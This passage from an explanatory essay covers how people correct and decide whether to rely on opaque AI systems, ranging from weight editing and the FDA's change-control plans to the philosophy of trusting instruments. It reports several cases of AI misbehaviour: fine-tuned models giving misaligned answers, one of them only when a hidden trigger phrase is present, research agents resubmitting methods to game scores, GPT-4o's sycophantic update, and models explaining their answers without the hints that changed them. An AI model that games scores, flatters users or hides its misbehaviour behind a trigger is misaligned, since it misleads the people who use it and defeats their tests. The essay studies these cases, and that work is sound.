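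| Adjust the outputs | Nothing, if checks on similar cases have shown the size of the error | Correct outputs that get the same adjustment |
| Edit the weights | Which weights produce the error | Related facts, and unrelated ones that depend on the same weights |
| Retrain | Which examples would teach the right behaviour | Any output |
| Return to an earlier version | That the error arrived with an update | Everything else in the update, including its improvements |
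| Restrict the use | The conditions under which the error occurs | Users lose the correct answers given under those conditions |

The company behind the chatbot could add a rule that replaces 39.8 with 29.8 in any answer about gallium. This would fix the Celsius figure, but the chatbot might still give 313 K to someone who asked in kelvins. The eye clinic can adjust its network's results more generally by changing the probability at which it treats a photograph as positive. If it raises this threshold from 50% to 70%, it will call back fewer healthy patients but miss more sick ones.

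### Correcting an average with a checked sample

A more exact correction is possible when someone needs only an average. Suppose a health authority wants to know what share of patients have diabetic retinopathy. The network marks 30% of 10,000 ungraded photographs as positive. Doctors then grade 400 more photographs, chosen at random from the same population:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
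| Network says positive | 96 | 28 | 124 |
| Network says negative | 8 | 268 | 276 |
| Total | 104 | 296 | 400 |

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine the two sets. They take the network's average over the large set and subtract its average error in the checked set. The network marked 124 of the 400 photographs positive when 104 were, so its figure was too high by 20/400, or 5 percentage points. The corrected share is

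0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25

The margin of error has two parts, one for each set. In the checked set, count each false positive as an error of +1, each false negative as −1 and each correct result as 0. The average squared error is (28 + 8)/400 = 0.09. Subtracting the square of the average error, 0.05² = 0.0025, gives a variance of 0.0875. In the large set, the variance of the network's results is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Dividing each variance by the number of photographs and adding gives the 95% margin:

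1.96 × √(0.0875/400 + 0.21/10,000) ≈ 0.030

The authority can therefore report 25%, give or take 3 points. If it had used only the doctors' 400 grades, it would have reported 104/400 = 26%, with a margin of

1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74/400) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 points. To reach 3 points without the network, the doctors would have had to grade about 800 photographs. The network helps because its errors vary less than the disease itself does (a variance of 0.0875 against 0.192), and the doctors' sample has to measure only the errors.

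Survey statisticians have long used a similar method, the difference estimator. The method does not require knowing how the network works, so the network's opacity is not a problem for this purpose. But the checked photographs must come from the same population as the rest, the network must not have trained on them, and the doctors' grades must be right. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some forms of distribution shift, but a clinic cannot assume that the 5-point correction from another clinic with different patients will apply to its own.

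A bad enough network makes the estimate less precise. If it had made 48 false positives and 28 false negatives among the 400, the correction would still be 5 points, but the margin would be slightly wider than the one from the doctors' grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a version that in effect gives poor predictions less weight.

The method corrects the overall share but not any single patient's result. In the checked sample, about 23% of the network's positive results were false alarms, and about 3% of its negative results were missed cases. Nobody knows which results are wrong among the 10,000 ungraded photographs, and 0.05 cannot be subtracted from a diagnosis. When the chemist subtracts 0.8 °C, by contrast, she corrects every reading to which the offset applies. The health authority can use the corrected share to plan how many eye doctors to hire, but a patient with a positive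 result still does not know whether it is a false alarm.

### Editing one fact in the weights

To correct the gallium answer itself, a developer could try to change the weights that produce it. Two years before he studied the 9.11 error, Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) published a method for this called ROME. It treats part of a language model as a lookup table. A layer takes the numbers that represent a subject, *k*, and multiplies them by its weights, *W*. The result, *Wk*, contributes to what the model writes about the subject. To get a new result *v*, the simplest edit replaces *W* with

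*W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying this by *k* gives exactly *v*. But the edit also affects any other subject whose numbers overlap with *k*. If *k* is (1, 0) and another subject is (0.6, 0.8), the second subject gets 60% of the change intended for the first. Superposition makes some overlap hard to avoid, though ROME reduces the damage by steering the edit away from patterns that are common in other text. In one demonstration, the researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then described the tower's surroundings there.

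Some other facts *should* change after an edit. If a developer changes gallium's melting point from 39.8 to 29.8 °C, the model should also give it as 303 K and stop saying that gallium is solid on a 35 °C day. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues built a test of such consequences from 5,000 edits. In one, a model that has just learned that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also name him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods often failed to make these changes. The researchers got the best results by leaving the weights unchanged and stating the new fact in the prompt.

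It is also unclear how much tracing helps with editing a model. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where a tracing method located a fact barely predicted which layer was best to edit. This is surprising because ROME's inventors had used tracing to justify their choice of layers. An edit can apparently override a fact without modifying the part of the model that stores it.

Damage also accumulates over repeated edits. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that a model edited many times in sequence gradually forgot earlier edits and got worse at other tasks, until its performance collapsed. Newer methods try to prevent this, including AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues presented in 2025. It allows only changes that leave the layer's results for a large sample of other facts nearly the same, and its developers reported much less damage after long series of edits.

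In other work from 2025, Wanli Yang and colleagues found that editing methods with reported success rates of about 96% succeeded only 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions. In the earlier tests, testers gave the model the correct answer up to each token and checked only whether it predicted the next one. Continuing a number after being given "29." is much easier than producing it from the start. Single edits may still be useful, but a developer has to test them with the questions users ask, including questions about related facts.

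### Narrow training with broad effects

A developer retrains a model by supplying examples of the right behaviour, and the training program chooses which weights to change. The examples may also have unwanted effects on the model's behaviour well beyond their subject.

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o additional training on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The researchers classed about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned. For example, it recommended that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers named the effect "emergent misalignment".

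The researchers checked whether the flawed code alone caused the misaligned answers. They trained another model on replies with the same flaws, but in these examples the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model gave almost no misaligned answers. The intention implied by the examples apparently mattered more than the code.

In another of their experiments, they trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. Its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned when the phrase was present and mostly normal when it was not. Someone who tested the model after training without knowing the phrase could have missed the misalignment.

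Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, confirmed that the effect is broad but uneven across questions. They also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict its score on each question afterwards. If this works for other kinds of training, developers may learn where to look for side effects before training begins.

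Developers have little reason to train a model on concealed security flaws, so Betley's 20% is not an estimate of the side effects of an ordinary correction. The damage may also be easy to undo. In June 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour in such a model. The experiments still show that a developer cannot predict from the subject of the training examples which answers will change. The chemist does not have this problem when she rejoins the mercury in her thermometer, because the repair acts on one column of liquid.

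### Automated researchers and ten failures

The spread of training to other cases can also be useful, because a developer who corrects a fault in a few thousand examples wants the correction to apply beyond them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the most favourable recent evidence for this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to develop training methods against ten faults, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), hallucination, deception and following instructions hidden in a document. The target models were small, with 2 to 7 billion weights.

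For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes and received its scores. It could then see what the others had tried before it made its next proposal. The agents could not use benchmark questions for training or copy the answers of a stronger model. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

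share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap. To combine the three to five benchmarks for a fault, the researchers used the geometric mean, which punishes neglect of any one of them. If a method closes 50%, 40% and 1% of the gaps on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is about 30%, but the geometric mean is

(0.50 × 0.40 × 0.01)^(1/3) ≈ 0.13

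or 13%.

For each fault, the researchers hid one further benchmark from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the model trained with the top-ranked method did better than the original. The researchers also had another AI model hold conversations designed to provoke each fault, and the trained models behaved better in almost all of these comparisons. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

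An error described as "mitigated" may be only partly corrected. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap. The leading scores are also somewhat inflated because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

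To check for side effects, the researchers tested each trained model on general knowledge (300 questions), school mathematics (200) and following instructions (200). They rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model lay entirely below the interval for the original. This test is lenient because so few questions produce wide intervals. If the original model follows the instructions in 80% of 200 prompts, its interval extends down to about 74.5%. The interval for a trained model that scores just above 68% extends up to about the same point, so the trained model could lose almost 12 points and still pass.

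The ability to follow instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Mathematics scores fell by 10 points for the method against reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way it is scored. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check only rules out a collapse. Any one of the drops in instruction following could be due to chance, but all ten together are hard to explain by chance, even given that several methods share a target model and all share the same 200 prompts. The corrections probably made the models worse at following instructions.

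Retraining against one fault can also make another worse, so when the team applied their approach to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they had the agents work on all ten faults together and rejected any method that significantly worsened one. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on a test of conversations, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the agents had been improving their score on the same kind of test, so 65% may be too high.

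These results apply to faults that somebody has already described and can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much research on making AI systems safe is harder to judge, and that automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept this limit. Without a benchmark for a fault, a developer has no score for the agents to improve.

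### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI was in that position with sycophancy in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. As with the error sources in the clinic's uncertainty budget, testing the changes one at a time did not reveal their combined effect.

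Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding and conversation generally looked good. The ratings and behaviour of a small group of users who tried the update also suggested that they liked it. But none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Its expert testers were not specifically looking for it either. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some reported that the model "felt" slightly off. Despite these reports, the company released the update because the test results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

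The users' approval was weak evidence because it had the same fault as the training. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them, and it will also do well in a trial that depends on their ratings. Biologists who looked for mesosomes in chemically treated cells had a similar problem, since they made the same error each time they repeated the observation.

OpenAI made two corrections. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This was quick and reduced the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company only needed to know that the fault had come with the update to decide on this step. Its explanation of the cause came later and was still tentative.

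Returning to the old version also meant giving up the update's intended improvements, including better use of memory and more recent data. This option is useful only if the company has kept an earlier version without the fault, so it would not help if every version of the chatbot has given 39.8 °C for gallium.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is hard to quantify. It also concluded that its tests would never catch everything.

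### Restricting the use

When people cannot remove an error, they can sometimes avoid the conditions that produce it. The eye clinic could use its network only on photographs from the four types of camera in its training data and send those from a fifth type to a doctor. The clinic needs good evidence that the network does worse on the fifth type, but it does not need to know why. The drawback is that the doctor also has to grade the photographs from that type that the network would have graded correctly.

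A clinic can enforce such a rule because each image file usually records which camera took the image. A chatbot company would find this harder because users can ask about melting points in many different ways. A filter that recognises these questions will also make errors, so it needs testing too.

### Testing again after a change

After any correction, someone has to check what else it changed. Suppose the clinic tests its old and new networks on the same 1,000 graded photographs. The old one gets 900 right and the new one 912. The clinic compares the results photograph by photograph and finds that the new network corrected 30 errors and introduced 18 others.

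The improvement is 30 − 18 = 12 photographs. Only the 48 photographs on which the networks differ affect this figure, and its 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √48 ≈ 14. The clinic therefore cannot yet be confident that the new network is better. It should also look at the 18 new errors. If most are advanced cases that the old network caught, the clinic might keep the old network despite its lower score.

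The clinic has to run the whole test again after every change, because it has no equivalent of the chemist's single check in ice.

In the United States, makers of medical devices with AI can agree with the FDA in advance on how they will change and retest those devices. They submit a "predetermined change control plan" when they apply to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new application each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) gives recommendations for these plans. The recommendations are final but not binding, though federal law provides for the plans themselves.

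A plan describes the changes, sets out the methods for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of the retinal network might plan to retrain it for a fifth camera, and would state beforehand how accurate the network must be on that camera. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the tests must also verify that specifications the change does not target have not got worse, so the maker would also test the network on the four old cameras.

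According to the December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, test data should be independent of the data used to train and tune the network, and should generally come from several sites that supplied none of the training or tuning data. The people in the test data should resemble the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease. The label should state that software updates may change how the device performs.

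If the retrained network fails the agreed criteria, the maker has departed from the plan. Selling the changed device would generally be illegal, and the FDA could seize it or go to court. This process is stricter than OpenAI's in April 2025, when the company weighed the evidence after seeing the results. But fixed criteria would not have caught the sycophancy, because nobody had written a criterion for it.

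Changes made under these plans must stay within the device's intended use, according to Healthcare Dive. It also reported that by November 2024 the FDA had authorised plans for some devices, but had not authorised any device that adapts by itself during use. In August 2026 an international forum of regulators finalised principles for other countries that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

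This approach is harder to apply to devices built on language models, because their inputs and outputs are open-ended. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices, with comments due by 19 October. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper is not guidance and does not commit the agency to anything. Many of these devices depend on another company's model, which the device maker may know little about, so it can be difficult to tell whether an error comes from the device or the underlying model.

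The paper suggests testing such devices somewhat as hospitals test doctors, first on knowledge and safe behaviour and then under realistic clinical conditions. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers would repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of the outputs, and watch for declining performance.

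## Deciding whether to rely on a system that nobody fully understands

The eye clinic can repeatedly test and correct its network, but errors will remain, and the staff will still be unable to follow how it reaches a result. They have to decide whether to act on its results anyway. The chemist can easily make the same decision about her thermometer because she has a calibration certificate and knows how mercury behaves. Philosophers disagree about whether anything comparable can justify relying on a neural network.

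In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) assumes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He asks what justifies them. People usually believe a result because its source has been right before, because they know how an instrument works, or because an expert has good reasons for it. Duede argues that deep learning fits none of these cases.

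### Duede's argument

Duede argues that the success of deep learning in general is poor evidence for any one network, since nobody has counted the failed attempts to train networks. A network's own test record is much better evidence, but it covers only cases like those in the test. D'Amour's team had shown that networks with equal scores can behave differently on new photographs. Duede adds that extreme cases are far more common in many kinds of real data than a bell curve would suggest.

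Suppose a network estimates the cost of insurance claims, and the chance that a claim exceeds *x* thousand dollars is *x*^(−1.5). In a test of 1,000 claims, the largest will typically be around $100,000, because 100^(−1.5) is 1/1,000. The chance of a claim above $1 million is 1,000^(−1.5), or about 1 in 32,000, so among a million claims, about 32 will be more than ten times as large as the largest in the test. If claims followed a bell curve, a claim ten times as far from the average as the most extreme one in the test would practically never occur.

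Someone who understood the network might be able to tell whether it would handle such a claim. Since nobody does, Duede concludes that the record alone cannot establish where the network is reliable.

Duede contrasts neural networks with instruments such as the Geiger counter. In the counter, radiation frees an electron in a gas, an electric field drives that electron into other atoms, and the electrons they release produce a pulse that the device can count. People trust the counter's reading because a physical process links it to the radiation. Duede argues that a neural network's output depends instead on a mathematical function, which the computer only carries out and which a person with enough time could work through with a pencil.

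Other instruments depend on a known procedure. For example, no exact formula describes how a double pendulum swings, so a program calculates its motion in many small steps. Mathematicians know why this works and how small the steps must be. Programmers can also write down and run the procedure that a trained network follows, but they do not know what principles it implements or when those principles apply. They therefore lack Creel's first two kinds of knowledge, of the algorithm and of how the code carries it out.

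Relying on a neural network can also be compared with relying on an expert. A physicist who cannot follow a proof may still believe the theorem because mathematicians have checked it. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that such a chain of authority must end with somebody who has the evidence. Duede is willing to suppose that a network has reasons for its outputs, but nobody can examine them. Maps of the pixels that influence an output only let scientists infer what the network responds to, and scientists do not usually assess a colleague's claim by estimating how she would have answered a slightly different question.

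Duede thinks scientists must justify their use of deep learning in a new way, but he does not conclude that they should stop using it. He finds a promising start in research that studies networks by observation and experiment, much as scientists study nature. He does not work out how much of this evidence would be enough.

### Galileo's telescope

Duede concedes that physical instruments can be opaque too. Seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how their lenses magnified, and the optics of the time could not fully explain refraction, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone had the concept of pH. Duede says they were justified in relying on these devices because, once they had found the conditions under which a device worked, physics ensured that it would keep working in those conditions.

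The clinic might say the same of its network, whose fixed weights give nearly the same result every time for the same photograph. Duede answers that a network is a mathematical function, not a physical instrument, and in a footnote he sets aside calibration by experiment for that reason.

This answer is not convincing as it stands. The clinic relies on a camera and a network together, and light from the patient's retina causes the final result just as heat causes mercury to rise. The last step in the chemist's digital thermometer is also a mathematical function, the one with two weights. And a pulse oximeter has a physical link to what it measures, but it still gave misleading readings for patients with dark skin.

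The telescope's success on earth did not show that it was reliable when pointed at the sky. In 1610 Martin Horky, a young Bohemian living in Bologna, wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that Galileo's instrument worked wonders on earth but gave false images of the heavens, showing single stars as double. A machine-learning researcher would call this a worry about distribution shift. By the end of the year, Kepler and Jesuit astronomers in Rome had seen Jupiter's moons through other telescopes. Their observations were better evidence of the telescope's reliability in the sky than further tests on distant towers could have been.

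Still, few things affect a telescope's image, and most of them change it gradually, so testing a telescope on a tower gives some evidence of how well it shows the moon. A network, by contrast, can change its answer because of a printed sticker or an unfamiliar camera. Duede's argument is stronger if it rests on this difference instead of on the physical link. The difference between networks and instruments is then one of degree, and people could come to rely on an opaque network as they did on early telescopes if they had good reason to think its performance on tested cases would carry over to others.

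### Trust in the people behind an instrument

Most people who use a thermometer leave it to somebody else to judge whether it is reliable. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that with AI there is often nobody who can make that judgement for them.

She draws on a widely held view that members of a large research team have to trust one another, because they cannot check everything their colleagues do and often lack the training to try. Trust in this sense is more than reliance. A climber relies on a rope and is disappointed if it breaks, but a colleague who invents data has betrayed the team. Only someone who can take responsibility for their actions can be trusted in this way.

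A biologist who does not understand her microscope trusts the people who built it, who do understand it, rather than the microscope itself. She also trusts them to have made acceptable choices, such as how many false alarms to allow in order to miss fewer real cases. This trust survives ordinary opacity, where only the user lacks understanding, but is undermined if a network is essentially opaque, meaning that no human can know all its relevant elements, because then its developers cannot know them either. Koskinen calls the resulting reliance "blind".

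Koskinen considers whether a scientist and an AI system might together count as one larger agent, with the scientist taking responsibility for both. The philosophers Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow such agents only if the human can monitor how the instrument is working, which an opaque system prevents. Andy Clark drops this condition, but Koskinen finds that his account no longer fits the view of trust she started from.

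In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) replies that Koskinen asks too much of the person responsible. She requires that person to understand everything relevant that happens inside the system. Peters proposes a weaker condition, that the person can design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

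One of Peters's examples is a three-year-old boy whose parents do not fully understand why he acts as he does, but are responsible if he damages a neighbour's property. Another is a scientist who cannot list all the assumptions and mental processes behind her own conclusions. If responsibility required full understanding, she could not be responsible even for her own work. Scientists cope with opaque minds through training, reporting rules and repeated experiments, and Peters thinks developers and independent auditors can set up similar checks for AI. He also warns that Koskinen's view could excuse companies from answering for systems they chose to build and sell.

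The example of the child shows that people can owe compensation for something they do not understand, but the parents' liability is not evidence that the boy is right about the melting point of gallium. The example of the scientist is better, because her colleagues can examine her data and her argument without knowing what went on in her head. Peters thinks explanations of a network's outputs could serve a similar purpose if they are faithful enough and researchers test them. The experiments with planted hints are a reason for caution, since the models' explanations often omitted the hints that had changed their answers.

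Peters seems right that someone can be responsible for a system without understanding all of it. But his weaker condition requires the system to be reliable, so the clinic still needs evidence that it is. He also points out that scientists can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a transparent model. When the data consist of a few meaningful quantities, such as age and blood pressure, simple models often do about as well as deep networks. Choosing a transparent model is less likely to help a clinic whose data are photographs.

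### Evidence of reliability from outside

The most developed case for relying on opaque systems is computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed for simulations in 2018. On this view, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives right results most of the time, whether or not anyone can follow the process. Koskinen reports that they named four sources of evidence that a process is reliable: checks that a program calculates correctly and that its results match measurements, checks that the results still hold when the assumptions change, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and expert knowledge.

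In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the view to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three groups of "reliability indicators". The first covers technical performance, which for the clinic's network would include its accuracy on photographs from other hospitals. The second covers the connection with scientific knowledge, for instance whether the disease grades correspond to damage that eye doctors recognise. The third covers scrutiny by others, such as independent teams that repeat the tests and publish the failures.

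Durán uses a notorious example to show why accuracy is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate people who were wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. Its AUC was 0.954, where 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%. They took this as evidence that the original result was not just overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples.

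Durán nevertheless counts the system as unreliable. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and courts, and no accepted science connects criminality with the shape of a mouth. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who write about misleading uses of data, suggested that the network had learned to tell a slight smile from a frown. The indicators in Durán's second group would have revealed the problem, even though the technical indicators looked excellent.

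Durán's account also explains how a transparent system can fail. Between 1985 and 1987, the radiotherapy machine Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Its software was possible for people to understand. He points to inadequate testing, cryptic error messages, poorly trained operators and the lack of a backup mechanism that could have stopped the beam.

But he admits that he has no general rule for weighing the indicators or settling conflicts between them. The clinic would then have a list of indicators that, like its list of error sources, it cannot combine into one figure. He also defines reliability over "an appropriate range of cases", and it is often unclear where that range ends for an opaque network. Scorzato's objection that any estimate of a network's reliability depends on a great many assumptions applies here too. Koskinen objects that the indicators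 may justify reliance but do not provide a person to trust.

### Opacity without AI

In *The philosophy of simulation* (2009), Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss argued that computer simulations raise few philosophical problems that models and experiments had not already raised. According to Duede, they thought opacity did not require a new epistemology, because scientists can still interpret both the equations in a simulation and the method for solving them. Duede largely accepts this for simulations, but the argument does not carry over easily to a trained network, which has no equations that scientists chose to describe its subject.

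Florian Boge and Paul Grünke add a third kind of opacity to Humphreys's two, "fundamental" opacity, in which nobody could know every relevant element. They argue that all three can occur without AI, and that opacity can come from a method rather than from complexity, as when instrument makers rely partly on rules of thumb. Their main example is from particle physics, where the interpretation of a result depends on uncertainties about the detector that physicists have to keep re-estimating and reducing.

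The measurement of a jet, a spray of particles from a collision, gives an idea of this work. A jet loses energy inside the detector in ways that nobody can calculate exactly, so the raw reading is usually too low. Physicists therefore look for collisions in which a jet flies off opposite a single photon, whose energy the detector measures more accurately. Momentum sideways to the beam must balance. If the photon has 100 units and the jet reads 92, the correction factor is

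100 / 92 ≈ 1.09

Other particles can upset the balance in a single collision, so physicists average over many.

If Boge and Grünke are right, opacity alone is not a good reason to reject a device, since the same rule would exclude particle detectors. But a physicist who does not fully understand her detector can still use conservation of momentum to work out what a reading should have been, whereas the clinic has no law that determines the right grade for a photograph and has to rely on doctors' judgements. Engineers also know what a detector is supposed to respond to, while Boge holds that people may not know what a network has learned.

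The size of this difference depends on the task. AI weather forecasts, for instance, can be checked independently every day against the actual weather. An image is harder to check when nobody can visit its subject or see it in any other way.

### Imaging a black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) is a group of radio telescopes around the world that observe together. In 2019 it published the first image of a black hole's shadow, a dark patch inside a bright ring, at the centre of the galaxy M87. The group's resolution is roughly the wavelength divided by the greatest distance between telescopes, which is close to the width of the Earth:

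0.0013 m / 12,700,000 m ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ radians

This is about 21 millionths of an arcsecond. The ring is about 42 millionths across, so the array can only just resolve it.

Each pair of telescopes measures one wave pattern in the image at a time, much as an MRI scanner does. With so few telescopes, most of the patterns are missing, and very different images fit the data. An algorithm has to fill the gaps with assumptions, for example that the image is fairly smooth. A black hole can't be imaged beside an object of known shape, such as the metal grid that microscopists used in Hacking's example, so the EHT team developed some of its algorithms with artificial data from known shapes, including a disk and a pair of blobs, to keep them from favouring rings. The team then compared the images from several algorithms and accepted the features that the images shared.

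Turning data from the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) into images can take years. The EHT released an image from its 2018 data in 2024 and one from its 2021 data in 2025, and future telescopes will collect much more data. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) ask whether astronomers should use faster machine-learning methods for some of this work, and whether those methods need to be understandable first.

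One learned method, PRIMO, has already produced an image. Lia Medeiros and colleagues used it in 2023 to make a picture of the M87 black hole, about twice as sharp, from the same 2017 data as the original. PRIMO is not a deep network. It uses dictionary learning, which builds images out of a stock of learned patterns:

1. The researchers took 30,720 snapshots from simulations of hot, magnetised gas around a black hole.
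2. A program found a set of patterns, *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on, that reproduce the snapshots when added in the right proportions.
3. It then searched for the proportions *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on for which the image *a*₁*E*₁ + *a*₂*E*₂ + … best matches the telescope data.
4. The patterns contain fine detail that the telescopes could not measure, so the finished image contains it too.

The extra sharpness therefore comes from the simulations. Suppose the fine detail in every snapshot is 0.4 times as strong as the coarse structure. If the telescopes measure a coarse signal of 10, PRIMO will add fine detail of strength 4. If the true strength is 2, the image will be wrong, and nobody will be able to tell from the data, because the telescopes did not measure the fine detail.

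### Which black hole images to believe

Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can rely on an opaque method without examining its inner workings if they meet certain conditions. The training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and astronomers must keep track of the biases their choices introduce. For a familiar kind of observation, they must also have tested the method on cases where other methods have already given trustworthy results. For a new kind, the method's results must agree with those of independent methods.

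Sandor Kruk and colleagues trained a classifier on asteroid trails that volunteers had marked in images from the Hubble telescope, then ran it on the whole archive. It found 2,487 possible new trails. The scientists looked at them and confirmed 1,701, or about 68%. Because they had checked these trails themselves, they could rely on them without knowing how the classifier worked. But checking the candidates does not show how many trails the classifier missed.

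A model trained on narrow data can test well and still fail on other data. In 2022 Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained a model on simulated universes to estimate how much matter a universe contains from the properties of a single galaxy. It was accurate to about 10%. But a model trained on one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and the researchers could not easily tell which of the patterns it had learned did not transfer.

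PRIMO has passed several tests of this kind. When its developers trained it on simulations of black holes spinning at one rate, it could still reconstruct simulated images of black holes spinning at other rates. In a separate study, researchers replaced the black hole simulations with random blobs, and the method still recovered the right images, though it needed more patterns.

PRIMO's agreement with the 2019 image is weaker evidence than it seems, because its developers set the black hole's mass partly from the EHT's earlier estimate, which came from the same 2017 data. PRIMO is therefore not fully independent of the methods people want to check it against, just as the repeated sightings of mesosomes were not independent of one another.

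Another method, α-DPI, has a built-in check. A neural network generates possible values for features such as the width of the ring, and an ordinary calculation then weights each value by how well it fits the data, divided by how often the network generates it. Suppose 80% of the network's samples have a width of 40 and the other 20% have a width of 44, and both widths were equally plausible beforehand. If the data fit 44 sixteen times better, 44 ends up with 16/17, or about 94%, of the probability, even though the network generated 40 more often. The network can be opaque because the division corrects for how often it generates each value. But the weighting cannot recover the right width if the network never generates it.

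Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers could use learned methods to monitor black holes that the EHT has already imaged, at the resolution it has already reached. If a surprising change appears, astronomers can run a conventional method on the same data to find out whether the learned method produced it. Doboszewski and Elder see little need to make the methods explainable in such cases. They do not consider the finest details in PRIMO's image reliable, because there is no independent way to confirm them yet. Medeiros's team also published a version of the image blurred to the telescope's normal resolution, and that version is safer to use.

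Doboszewski and Elder worry most about the opacity of simulations that people wrote themselves. The EHT compared its models of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, with eleven facts from observation. None of the standard models matched all eleven. Six experimental models did at first, but each failed at least one test when the team ran the simulation for longer. The scientists cannot tell whether the physics is incomplete, one of the measurements is wrong or the calculation is too coarse. Any method that learns from these simulations may reproduce their errors, so there is less reason to trust PRIMO for Sagittarius A* than for M87.

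This is a good argument for relying on opaque methods where strong checks exist. It is less useful for medicine, because an error in a black hole image is unlikely to hurt anyone. PRIMO is also a fairly simple method, so the case for deep networks depends more on α-DPI and the asteroid search.

### Four questions before relying on a result

These arguments suggest a short procedure for someone who has to use the outputs of an opaque system.

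1. Is there an independent check? The chemist can look up gallium in a handbook, and a doctor can grade a photograph again. A second chatbot is a weaker check if it learned from the same web pages, because both may repeat the same misprint. When no check exists yet, the output can still be a source of ideas. Peters notes that scientists seldom care where a hypothesis came from, as long as they test it before they believe it.

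2. Does the use match the tests? The clinic should compare its cameras, its patients and the version of its network with those in the published study. A difference does not prove that the network will fail, but it weakens the evidence from the old results. The clinic can test a sample of its own photographs before it relies on the rest.

3. What would an undetected error cost? A check is worth making when

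   *p* × *L* > *c*

   where *p* is the chance of an error that the check would catch, *L* the loss if nobody catches it and *c* the cost of the check. In the health authority's sample, about 3% of the network's negative results were missed cases. If a missed case costs the equivalent of $5,000 and a second reading costs $20, the expected loss is $150 per negative result, so the second reading is worthwhile. At one missed case in 1,000, it would be $5, and the clinic might check only a sample. Since *p* is itself uncertain, it is safer to use the highest value that the tests leave plausible.

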